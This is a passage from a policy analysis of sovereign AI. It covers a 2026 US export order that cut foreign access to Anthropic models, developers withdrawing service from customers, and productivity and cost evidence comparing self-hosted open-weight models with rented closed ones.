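G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains in France three days after the order. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned them and the heads of the AI companies that the United States' ability to "turn off the switch" overnight could harm both European economies and the AI firms themselves, according to *World leaders want American AI*. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, had similar concerns. Macron conceded that the order was a wake-up call about the dangers of AI, but called the limits a bad thing and the reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist", according to the Grenada Chronicle. He also promised more money for French AI as insurance in case cooperation failed, according to a wire report carried by WOKV.

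Allied governments asked for an exception. At the opening dinner, several delegations and Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, discussed a plan to let "trusted partners" use the restricted models. One diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes Macron leading further talks on the idea with leaders and technology executives. According to The National (2026), Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, hoped for "intensive co-ordination" with Washington, and the plan's supporters argued that sharing would help keep China from catching up.

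The companies also wanted the allies to stay together. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", and that Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum to set testing standards. Both companies sell AI to these countries, so they have a commercial interest in keeping the allies together.

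The summit seems to have produced little. A draft statement promised only to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, according to The Edge Singapore. Nine days later Commerce exempted some "trusted partners", but Anthropic described them as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. In early July the European Union was still negotiating for access to Mythos. Its substitute in the meantime was GPT-5.5-Cyber, from OpenAI, another American company.

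After the episode, Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and argued that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europeans had always known about their dependence but "never really felt" it. But she doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race, and preferred alliances and smaller models.

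The order strengthened an existing policy. The European Commission had published its plan for technological sovereignty on 3 June, nine days before the letter. In late June the EU and several member states also moved closer to Washington by joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of chips and minerals. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI developer Cohere, told Axios that governments would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells alternatives to American technology, but his description fits what the Europeans did.

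Competitors quickly used the order in their marketing. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists three examples. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released an open-weight model the next day and promised access without borders. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The paper calls all three announcements responses to the order. The slogans may have been, but training a large model takes longer than a day or two, so at least the first two projects must have begun before the order.

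Some critics expected the order to help China more directly. Niels Provos, who led security teams at Google and Stripe, said it gave companies everywhere a reason to adopt cheap Chinese open-weight models, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*. Lewis predicted the same, but neither gave figures for customers who had left. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* gives a milder account, in which American and European security specialists still trusted each other after years of joint work, while their governments began to discuss a future without guaranteed access.

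Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who opposed the order, told his followers that people who fear AI might welcome anything that slows its development. The order probably slowed it very little, because Anthropic kept the weights and could continue its research. The biggest obstacle to that research was the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees, which Commerce dropped for Mythos 5 after two weeks. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such a ban locks out most engineers at American laboratories, since up to 70 per cent of the technical staff are foreign-born. But many foreign-born people are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order didn't cover.

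To people outside the United States, a measure taken for safety looked the same as one taken for nationalist reasons. If the US government enforced a future slowdown by restricting foreigners' access while Americans kept the strongest models, other states would have the same reason to build their own as they had in June.

### Rules that governments wrote in advance

The June order came without published criteria, whereas an earlier American rule had many. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential treatment, countries under arms embargoes got almost nothing, and all other countries faced caps on the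 computing power they could import.

The rule put several American allies in its middle tier, and they objected. The Trump administration repealed it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, because it thought the rule stifled innovation. Thirteen months later, the same administration used a law that the repeal had left in place to restrict two models far more severely than the rule would have. The repeal therefore did not guarantee other countries lasting access.

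The tiers were harsh, but a government could read them, plan around the number of chips it could buy, and negotiate for a better tier. It could prepare for a confidential letter to a private company only by having another system ready.

China published its own draft in October 2026, listing 23 AI technologies for export control, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps and APIs. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for future open-source exports. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, explained the same month that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes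 effect.

China's draft rules would control copies of models that run abroad but leave remote access alone, whereas the American order cut off remote access to models that never left the company's computers. A government that has bought a Chinese system for its own data centre, partly to escape American control, could need Beijing's permission for the next version. Woodward and Rogoyski warned of this before the draft appeared and thought Chinese policy might tighten if someone used Chinese models in attacks on Chinese interests.

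### Refusals by developers

Companies also cut customers off on their own initiative. In June 2025 Anthropic ended most of the direct access to Claude models that it gave Windsurf, an American company that made a coding tool. Varun Mohan, then Windsurf's chief executive, said it got less than five days' notice. News reports had said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan explained that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf sent some requests through other companies that host Claude, and promoted Google's Gemini to its users. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and direct access returned in July after another company, Cognition, bought Windsurf.

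Anthropic acted to keep its model from a rival. Antitrust economists describe a similar danger when a supplier also competes with its customers. The notice was short enough to disrupt a small company, but the damage was limited because other developers sold good coding models. A customer's risk can also change even if the supplier does nothing, for example when someone offers to buy the customer.

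OpenAI blocked API traffic from China in July 2024, about two weeks after warning developers there. In September 2025, Anthropic began refusing service to any company more than half owned by firms from China or other unsupported countries, wherever the customer operates. A subsidiary in Singapore could therefore lose access because of its shareholders. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the policy would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

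A developer can also withhold a model from most customers from the start. Anthropic first gave Mythos to only a handful of organisations in spring 2026, because it considered no existing safeguards good enough for general use. It released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The safety argument for the delay was strong, since Mythos had found 23,019 software problems, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ. But the chosen organisations could begin repairing their systems months before other organisations.

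Staggered release, in which some users get a new model before others, rarely looks like a cut-off because it doesn't break contracts or interrupt service. Yet it may matter more than sudden withdrawal to a country worried about its defences. Keeping open-weight models in reserve doesn't help much, because they lack the capabilities the newest model adds. The country would need either an agreement on early access or a frontier developer of its own.

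The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about what a customer may do with a model. The Pentagon wanted terms that allowed "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic refused because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Kahn dates this to early March), which barred defence contractors from using its models on government contracts. Anthropic challenged the label in court. The break was not complete, since by late June federal agencies were among the first to regain access to Mythos 5.

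Here the government was the customer, and it ended its own access in a dispute over the terms. A smaller country's defence ministry would have less bargaining power over the same terms and no authority to punish the company. If the ministry ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it would have to obey only the licence and its own country's laws. That freedom will attract some people and worry others. Contractors that had no part in the dispute also had to change suppliers, because it made one of their tools unusable for government work.

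The table compares what customers could do in five of these cases.

| Case | Who decided | Notice | What customers could turn to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government | None | Older Claude models, other developers and open weights; nothing equal to Mythos |
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Developer | Under five days | Other hosts of Claude; Google's models |
| Chinese-owned customers, 2024 and 2025 | Developers | About two weeks from OpenAI; none from Anthropic | Chinese models |
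| First release of Mythos, spring 2026 | Developer | Most customers had no access to lose | Nothing equal |
| China's draft controls, October 2026 | Chinese government | A public draft | Copies already downloaded |

An account with a second developer would have replaced most of the access that Windsurf lost, and most of what ordinary users lost in June 2026. Open weights would protect against a wider American order. Only the restricted release of Mythos gives a state a reason to train its own frontier model, and training one is the most expensive remedy. These cases therefore support buying from several suppliers and keeping a reserve much more than building everything at home.

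### Satellites and encryption

The American satellite navigation system, GPS, is the usual precedent for building an alternative to a service that still works. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Europe's Galileo, China's BeiDou and Russia's revived GLONASS, which they say cost tens of billions of dollars in total. They think the possibility that the US might deny access to GPS was enough to drive all three projects. They find American promises even less credible for AI, because private companies control it and owe duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

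Satellite navigation is a limited precedent for sovereign AI. Galileo began service in 2016 and BeiDou reached global coverage in 2020, long after the projects started, but satellites need replacing only every decade or so, whereas an AI model can fall behind in months. Europeans also kept using GPS. An ordinary phone combines several systems to get a more accurate position, so Galileo is useful every day as well as in a crisis. If people would use a national AI model only when American ones stopped working, its value as insurance would have to justify the whole cost.

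Encryption shows the limits of a supplier's control over a technology. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that American export rules in the 1990s treated strong encryption like a weapon, so companies could not freely sell it abroad. Netscape, maker of the leading web browser, sold a foreign version with much weaker keys than the American one. The controls failed because researchers published the methods, programmers shared free software that used them, and American companies complained about lost sales. The government had lifted most of the restrictions by 2000.

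Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, cited the failure of encryption controls on the night of the June order. That failure is a good guide to open weights, which people can copy almost for free, but not to closed models, whose users hold no copy. Encryption controls required officials to stop mathematics from crossing borders, whereas the June order only required one company to turn off its servers, and it worked within hours. If governments learn from both episodes, they will find closed models easy to control and may press developers to keep their best weights private. States that download open weights as insurance against losing access would then have fewer strong models to download.

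### How often will it happen?

These cases show that access is sometimes withdrawn, that allies are not exempt and that there may be no notice, but they don't establish the yearly chance of a cut-off, which the decision rule in the previous section requires. The June order is the only publicly known case of a government cutting off foreign users of a running frontier model. Counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023, that is one event in about 3.7 years, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from one order every 150 years to three every two years. That range includes the 10 per cent yearly chance in the earlier example, but also almost any other figure a planner might choose.

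Even this range assumes that the risk stays constant, which it probably doesn't. It could rise because Commerce now has a precedent and a working relationship with the developers, and because models are becoming more useful in war. It could also fall, since the order embarrassed the US government in front of its allies and early government testing might catch problems before release. The count may also be too low. Is-informed letters are confidential, and this one became public at once because Anthropic had to shut off a product used by a very large number of people. A similar letter about a few foreign customers might never become public.

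Two facts support the view that the danger is exaggerated. Fable 5 returned in less than three weeks, and suppliers lose money while they withhold a model. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) points out that Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations depend on worldwide adoption. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and Sacks wanted the affair to end quickly. The company and at least part of the government therefore had strong reasons to restore service.

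The prospect of lost revenue is a convincing reason to doubt that American firms would abandon Europe on a whim, but it is less reassuring about a serious conflict. The June dispute was about a technical fault, so a new filter could end it, but a filter would not settle a dispute over tariffs, Greenland or a war. Anthropic's policy on Chinese-owned firms also shows that a developer will give up substantial revenue when it thinks security is at stake. The lost-revenue argument is strongest for ordinary commercial models sold to friendly countries and weakest for models such as Mythos, which developers and governments already ration. Foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos when everyone else had regained access to Fable 5.

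## Experiments on productivity and what an organisation's own model adds

The decision rule given earlier depends on two numbers that the record of cut-offs can't provide. V is what rented AI is worth to its user, and q is the share of that value that a replacement would keep. There is plenty of evidence about V, but it is easy to mistake for evidence about q. Large gains from AI are a reason to use it, but in most trials people got those gains from a model that somebody else owned, so those trials don't measure q.

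### How much AI raises output

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a trial in which over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, such as evaluating a vendor's contract. Some worked without AI and the rest had one of 13 language models, assigned at random. Each acceptable piece of work paid $15, so faster workers earned more per minute. Those with AI earned 81 per cent more per minute than those without. Expert graders also gave their work a higher average mark, 3.91 out of 7 against 3.32 for work done without AI. Differences this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance alone (p is about 0.001 or less for both).

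AI helped much less with tasks that required several steps in other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. It raised earnings, including bonuses for good work, by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing but by only $0.34 on these multi-step tasks, a gain that could be due to chance. But participants could use the AI only through a text chat window, so the trial didn't test agents that operate the software themselves.

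Most earlier trials had similar results. According to the review in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), programmers with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a set task 55.8 per cent faster, and an AI assistant in a call centre helped novices most. But consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19 per cent less likely to reach the right answer.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has questioned whether its well-known finding that AI slowed programmers down still holds (METR, 2026). In the original study, from February to June 2025, it randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks that experienced open-source programmers had chosen from their own projects. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent confidence interval: 2 to 39 per cent longer). METR began a second study that August, with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers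 now took 18 per cent less time with AI (38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

METR doesn't trust the new figures. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Both remove the work on which AI helps most, so the true gain is probably larger. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), recent models seem to speed programmers up materially, which is probably right, though the trial doesn't establish it.

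The gains also depend on who uses the AI. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve. AI helped everyone, and less educated people gained most. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had people teach themselves a technical subject and found that the gain depended on how well they could question the model and check its answers. Those who did this badly gained little or did worse. In a field experiment at Alibaba, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), customer-service staff with AI had better conversations with customers but didn't resolve more of their problems. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) collected 16 estimates for programmers from 14 studies, whose designs differ so much that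 a single average would mean little.

### From tasks to the economy

Firms report far smaller gains than researchers measured in the trials. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 finance executives around the end of 2025. Their answers imply that AI raised revenue per employee by about 0.6 per cent that year, though the executives perceived larger gains. Baslandze and colleagues think that revenue lags behind real improvements, but wishful thinking could also explain the difference, since METR found that programmers' estimates of their speed-up were quite unreliable. In another survey, *Firm Data on AI*, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

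These figures are compatible with the trials, because people use AI for only a small part of their work. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI sped up their work as much as it did in Merali's trial, they would do 2.7 hours of unaided work in that time. That would save 1.2 hours, or 3 per cent of a 40-hour week, and the firm gains less if the finished work then waits for somebody's approval.

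Economy-wide figures show even less. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, wrote in November that signs of higher American productivity from AI are "debatable and not large". He estimated that data-centre construction and the accompanying stock market boom have together raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent. That effect comes from extra spending and would exist even if AI did nothing for its users.

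According to Syverson (2026), American output per hour grew by about 1.5 per cent a year in the 2010s and has recently grown by roughly 2.5 per cent. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that the apparent boom disappears after an adjustment for how intensively firms are using their workers and machines. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute the pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI.

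Large gains may still come. Carollo and colleagues think them likely, and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson sees "the potential to have massive productivity gains", as Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, reports. Merali projects a rise of about 20 per cent in American productivity over ten years, using a method from the economist Daron Acemoglu:

share of tasks exposed to AI (0.199) × average gain on those tasks (1.751) × labour's share of costs (0.57) ≈ 0.199

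Acemoglu's own estimate was far lower. He assumed a gain of only 27 per cent on each task, and that firms would find only about 23 per cent of the exposed tasks worth automating within the decade. Merali assumes that they will automate all of them. With Acemoglu's share, Merali's projection falls below 5 per cent.

Merali's projection also gives a rough estimate of the productivity gains that AI's users would lose in a halt. The average gain of 175 per cent on each task assumes that models keep improving at their recent pace. If they stopped at the level Merali tested, the gain on each task would stay at 81 per cent, and the total productivity gain over ten years would be about 9 per cent instead of 20. By this estimate, slightly more than half of the decade's gain depends on better models, and the rest on wider use of existing models.

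### Own models against rented ones

The 13 models in Merali's experiment came out at different times, so the results can be used to estimate what an organisation loses by using an older one. Each year of progress cut the time for a task by about 8 per cent. People with AI worked 1.81 times as fast as people without it. With a model one year older, they would have worked about 1.67 times as fast and kept 82 per cent of the gain in speed. With a model six months older, they would have kept 91 per cent. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so the 85 per cent assumed in the earlier example looks reasonable for this kind of work. But the 8 per cent estimate has a p-value of about 0.04, which implies a range from almost nothing to about 15 per cent.

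Graders gave AI-assisted work about 4.35 out of 7 whether people used a weak model or a strong one. The strongest models scored above 6 when they worked alone, so people were making these models' answers worse. A weaker model therefore lowers quality more in an organisation that lets AI work without much human editing.

Companies have also compared models on their own work. The American delivery company DoorDash has to decide whether two shops' listings refer to the same product. In *Retrieve, Match, Escalate*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) first gave the hardest cases to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which could look at the pictures and search the web. GPT-5.4 was right 96.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for trained staff. DoorDash then replaced it with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on machines it controlled. For both models, 98 per cent of the declared matches were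 correct. Qwen found 88 per cent of the true matches and GPT-5.4 found 92 per cent, but Qwen cost about a seventh as much per pair, partly because DoorDash also replaced OpenAI's paid web search with its own. The tests used different samples, so the differences between these figures are approximate, but using AI clearly improved accuracy far more than changing the model reduced it.

DoorDash only needed to adjust Qwen's instructions, but smaller models often need fine-tuning. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes a Qwen model with 8 billion weights that learned a routine decision task from a larger model's recorded decisions. Before tuning, it failed to produce a usable answer in 23 per cent of cases. Afterwards, it agreed with human judges more often than the larger model did.

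*Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) describes a ranking system whose developers tuned a small Qwen model and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on the same 50,000 examples. They chose Qwen because it cost less, they could control its speed and no supplier could retire it, not because it ranked candidates better. In a preregistered test in *AgentFloor* (2026), Google's open-weight Gemma 4 was as accurate as GPT-5 on 30 tasks that required software tools, though both failed about 40 per cent of the time.

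Closed models still lead on some harder work. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 14.5 per cent higher than the open-weight GLM-5.1 on cancer-treatment decisions. But open-weight models made serious errors in 4 to 8 per cent of cases, compared with about 21 per cent for the more aggressive closed models, so a hospital might reasonably choose an open-weight model despite its lower average score.

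The closed model's biggest advantage was in programming. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) followed one programmer at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, for two periods of 28 days. The programmer used Claude Opus through Anthropic's API in the first period, and the open-weight GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 on Pegatron's own machines in the second. GLM-5.2 scores only slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.8 on a common index of general ability, at 51 points against 56. Yet 75 per cent of the changes the programmer saved in the GLM period were repairs, compared with 46 per cent in the Claude period.

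One likely reason is that a coding agent builds each step on the last, so small errors accumulate. But the two periods also differed in the software that drove the model, and Pegatron had compressed GLM to fit its chips. With one programmer and no random assignment, the study can't separate these causes. It may understate the gap, since many repairs in the Claude period were to testing equipment rather than the model's code.

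| Work | Own or open model | Compared with | Quality | Cost of own or open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching products (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen 3.6, untuned | GPT-5.4 | Equal precision; finds 88 per cent of matches against 92 | About one-seventh per pair |
| Routine decisions (*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*) | Qwen 8B, tuned | Its larger teacher | Own model more often correct, and 2.5 times faster | About one-seventh |
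| Tool use (*AgentFloor*) | Gemma 4, untuned | GPT-5 | Equal within about five points | One-fifteenth per solved task on a desktop computer; one-third on a rented chip |
| Cancer decisions (*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*) | GLM-5.1, untuned | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.325 against 0.372 | Under one-fifth, with both models rented |
| Programming (Peng and colleagues) | GLM-5.1 and 5.2, untuned | Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 75 per cent of changes were repairs, against 46 | 40 per cent less with shared chips; 44 per cent more with reserved ones |

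An organisation's own model does best on narrow decisions that recur thousands of times, where q is close to one and sometimes above it. Using a weaker model does much more harm to open-ended work by agents. Companies rarely publish their failed attempts, so the table probably overstates how well the small models perform. GPT-5 was also far from the strongest closed model by the time it was tested.

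### A locally run public service in Portugal

The Portuguese government's website, gov.pt, covers more than 2,300 public services, from passports to pensions. Since January 2025 it has offered a chatbot that runs on a large technology company's model. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes a competitor to this chatbot that the researchers built at the University of Lisbon with the agency responsible for the site.

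Both chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a set of documents and passes the relevant ones to the model along with the question. The Lisbon team copied about 2,300 pages from gov.pt and indexed them by paragraph. The model compares each question with up to ten titles to decide whether it concerns public services. If it does, the model answers from up to three documents; otherwise it asks the user to rephrase. The model is Gervásio 70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained further on Portuguese text. The team compressed it to run in about 48 gigabytes of graphics memory, which affordable consumer chips can provide.

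The test consisted of 146 questions, each in a short and a wordier version. The website contained the answers to 125 of them. The other 21 were traps, such as a request for a codfish recipe or a question about claiming back the cost of a Tarot reading. Llama 3.3 then scored each answer from 0 to 5 by its similarity to the correct one.

| System | Short questions | Wordier questions |
|---|---|---|
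| Gervásio 70B with retrieval | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| gov.pt chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B alone | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 3.29 | 3.45 |
| Gervásio 8B with retrieval | 2.84 | 2.70 |

The top two systems are effectively tied. The local one leads by 0.12 on short questions, which is fewer than 18 points in total across 146 questions, so the lead would disappear if four answers dropped from full marks to zero. Branco and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They also built Gervásio from the same model they used as the judge, which may give higher scores to phrasing like its own.

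In a separate test of 61 improper requests, the gov.pt chatbot declined all of them and the local one declined 60. But the local chatbot was too cautious with ordinary users, scoring zero on 6 per cent of legitimate questions because it mistook them for off-topic ones.

Heavy use slowed the service down. When 100 people sent requests at once to two copies of the large model running on ten Nvidia chips, half of them waited over 23 seconds for 100 tokens, about a short paragraph. With 500 people, half waited over a minute. The 8-billion-weight version was much faster but, as the table shows, much less accurate. Branco and colleagues conclude that government agencies can comfortably afford such a service, but they publish no cost figure.

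Portugal would control the running model and the questions citizens send it, although the base model and the chips are American designs. That control is enough to keep the service going through an order like the one of June 2026. But a chatbot that answers from official web pages is one of the easier things to bring in-house, and its success doesn't imply that a ministry could do the same with coding agents or the search for security flaws.

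### Private data, local languages and newer models

The Portuguese scores also help separate the effect of language training from the effect of documents. Training on Portuguese raised Llama's score on short questions by 0.24. Giving Gervásio the government's documents raised the score by a further 0.61. Branco and colleagues didn't test plain Llama with the documents, so it's unclear whether the service needed a Portuguese model.

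Model size mattered more than training on Portuguese. Plain Llama 70B scored higher without documents than the small Portuguese model did with them. A state that trains a small model on its own language may therefore find that a larger foreign model still performs better in that language. Portuguese is widely spoken, though, and such training may help more with languages that have little text online.

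Google measured the value of private data more directly by tuning its Gemini model on the company's own engineering data and comparing the result with ordinary Gemini in a blind, randomised test among 29,000 users. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports that users of the tuned model needed 23.1 per cent fewer exchanges and accepted 4.5 per cent more of the suggested code. This is good evidence that private data can improve even a strong model. But Google could tune a frontier model because it had made one, whereas most firms have less data and can own only a weaker model.

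*Towards Faithful Industrial RAG* (2026) compared an advertising help system trained for its subject with a standard one built on the open-weight DeepSeek-V3. The share of answers that users disliked fell by almost half, from 0.26 to 0.14 per cent, or 12 fewer disliked answers per 10,000. The developers changed the search system and the training together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the data.

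A stronger general model can outweigh the gains from tuning a weaker one. In *An empirical study of LoRA-based fine-tuning of large language models* (2026), untuned GPT-4.1 wrote better software tests than every open-weight model tested, including those tuned for the task. Tuning improved GPT-4.1 further.

There is little direct evidence on how long a specialised model stays ahead, but general models can improve very quickly. GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, scored 40 on the index that Peng and colleagues use, and GLM-5.2, released in June, scored 51. A firm that tuned GLM-5.1 would have had about two months before a much better base model was free to download. It could tune GLM-5.2 too if it had kept its examples and tests. These stay useful longer than any set of tuned weights, and a firm can own them even if it rents its model.

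Useful examples needn't come from people, either. DoorDash trained a tiny text model to settle its easy cases, using 5.3 million pairs of listings labelled by two larger AI models. It kept only the pairs on which the two models agreed, and these replaced 40,000 human labels. The listings were DoorDash's own, but the labels came from general models that its competitors can also use.

### Gains that rivals share

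Suppose several firms sell a report for 100 that costs them 90 to write. If they all rent the same AI and their costs fall from 90 to 70, competition should eventually push the price down to about 80. Customers then get the savings, and each firm earns about 10 per report, as before. A firm that refused to use AI would lose about 10 on every sale, so firms have to adopt AI, but renting it is enough to avoid that loss.

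If one firm can use its own records to cut costs by another 5, it can still charge 80 and keep the difference until its rivals find something equivalent. Only this second kind of gain gives a firm a productivity reason to own its model, because ownership can help keep the gain exclusive. Open weights alone don't provide an exclusive gain, since everyone can download them. DoorDash has saved money by switching to Qwen, but any other delivery company can do the same.

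Research cited in *Generative AI in Action* suggests that an AI assistant spread the methods of the best workers to less skilled ones. This benefits a company when the methods stay inside it. But a supplier that learned from several competing companies could spread one company's methods to the others, and a customer would struggle to check whether the supplier was keeping a promise not to.

Even then, a firm has alternatives to owning a model. It can keep its documents on its own machines and send a rented model only the passages each question requires, or it can fine-tune a closed model and accept that it will lose the tuned weights if it leaves the provider. Owning the model makes most sense when the passages it would have to send are secret, or when losing the tuned weights would hurt the firm too much.

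A government has less reason than a firm to want a productivity gain that others don't share. Portugal loses nothing if Spain's tax office also starts to answer questions faster. Outside defence and intelligence, the productivity case for a state's own model therefore depends on needs that foreign suppliers neglect, such as support for languages with few speakers.

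## What renting, hosting and training a model cost

An organisation that rents a model pays for the text it sends and receives, while one that runs its own pays for machines and staff by the hour, even when nobody is using the model. At current prices, running a model can therefore be cheaper than renting one only if the organisation uses it heavily.

### Prices for rented models

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, and they charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest closed model on general sale, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI charged $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of its current flagship, and a fifth as much for the smaller GPT-6 Sol. DeepSeek charged far less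 for its open-weight V4 Pro when CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated it in April.

The last column of the table assumes nine tokens read for every token written.

| Model | Per million tokens read | Per million written | Per million at nine to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | $10 | $50 | $14.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | $8 | $40 | $11.20 |
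| GPT-6 Sol (closed) | $2 | $10 | $2.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | $1.74 | $3.48 | $1.91 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (closed) | $0.75 | $4.50 | $1.13 |

The savings vary widely between open-weight models. Tunguz (2026), a technology investor, used the same mix in July and found that the median leading open-weight model cost only about 15 per cent less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90 per cent less.

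List prices are a poor guide to the final bill, partly because models need different numbers of tokens for the same job. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which is about equally capable. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Britain's AI Security Institute found larger savings on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Tasks that both models always solved cost $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with the open-weight GLM-5.2.

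Running an agent also costs much less per token than the list price suggests. When AISI had Opus attack a simulated network, 100 million tokens cost about $85, or 85 cents per million. This is probably because an agent rereads the same text at every step, and developers charge little for text they have already stored. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges 20 cents per million tokens of stored text, one-fortieth of the normal rate.

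### When a server pays for itself

The main cost of running a model is the chips. The standard rental chip is still Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. In October, buyers paid about $2.74 an hour for one, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). IntuitionLabs found list prices of $3.99 at the cloud company Lambda and $6.88 at Amazon that month.

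Prices for newer chips are even less certain. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, whereas Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $5.45 for the newest chips. That median includes a consumer graphics card, which probably explains part of the difference.

Let H be the hourly cost of a server, W the hourly cost of the staff who run it, N the millions of tokens it can process per hour, and u the share of its capacity in use. The cost per million tokens is then:

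(H + W) ÷ (N × u)

Self-hosting is cheaper than a rental price p when u is greater than (H + W) ÷ (N × p).

Suppose a firm rents eight H100s at Lambda's price, or $31.92 an hour in total. It employs two engineers at $200,000 a year each, or $45.66 for every hour of the year. The server handles 10,000 tokens a second, nine-tenths of them input, or 36 million an hour. The salaries and the speed are assumptions. The speed is less certain because it varies several-fold with the model, the length of the texts and the engineers' skill. The table shows the resulting cost per million tokens.

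| Share of capacity in use | One server, no staff | One server, two engineers | Ten servers, four engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | $17.73 | $43.10 | $22.81 |
| 20 per cent | $4.43 | $10.78 | $5.70 |
| 50 per cent | $1.77 | $4.31 | $2.28 |
| 80 per cent | $1.11 | $2.69 | $1.43 |

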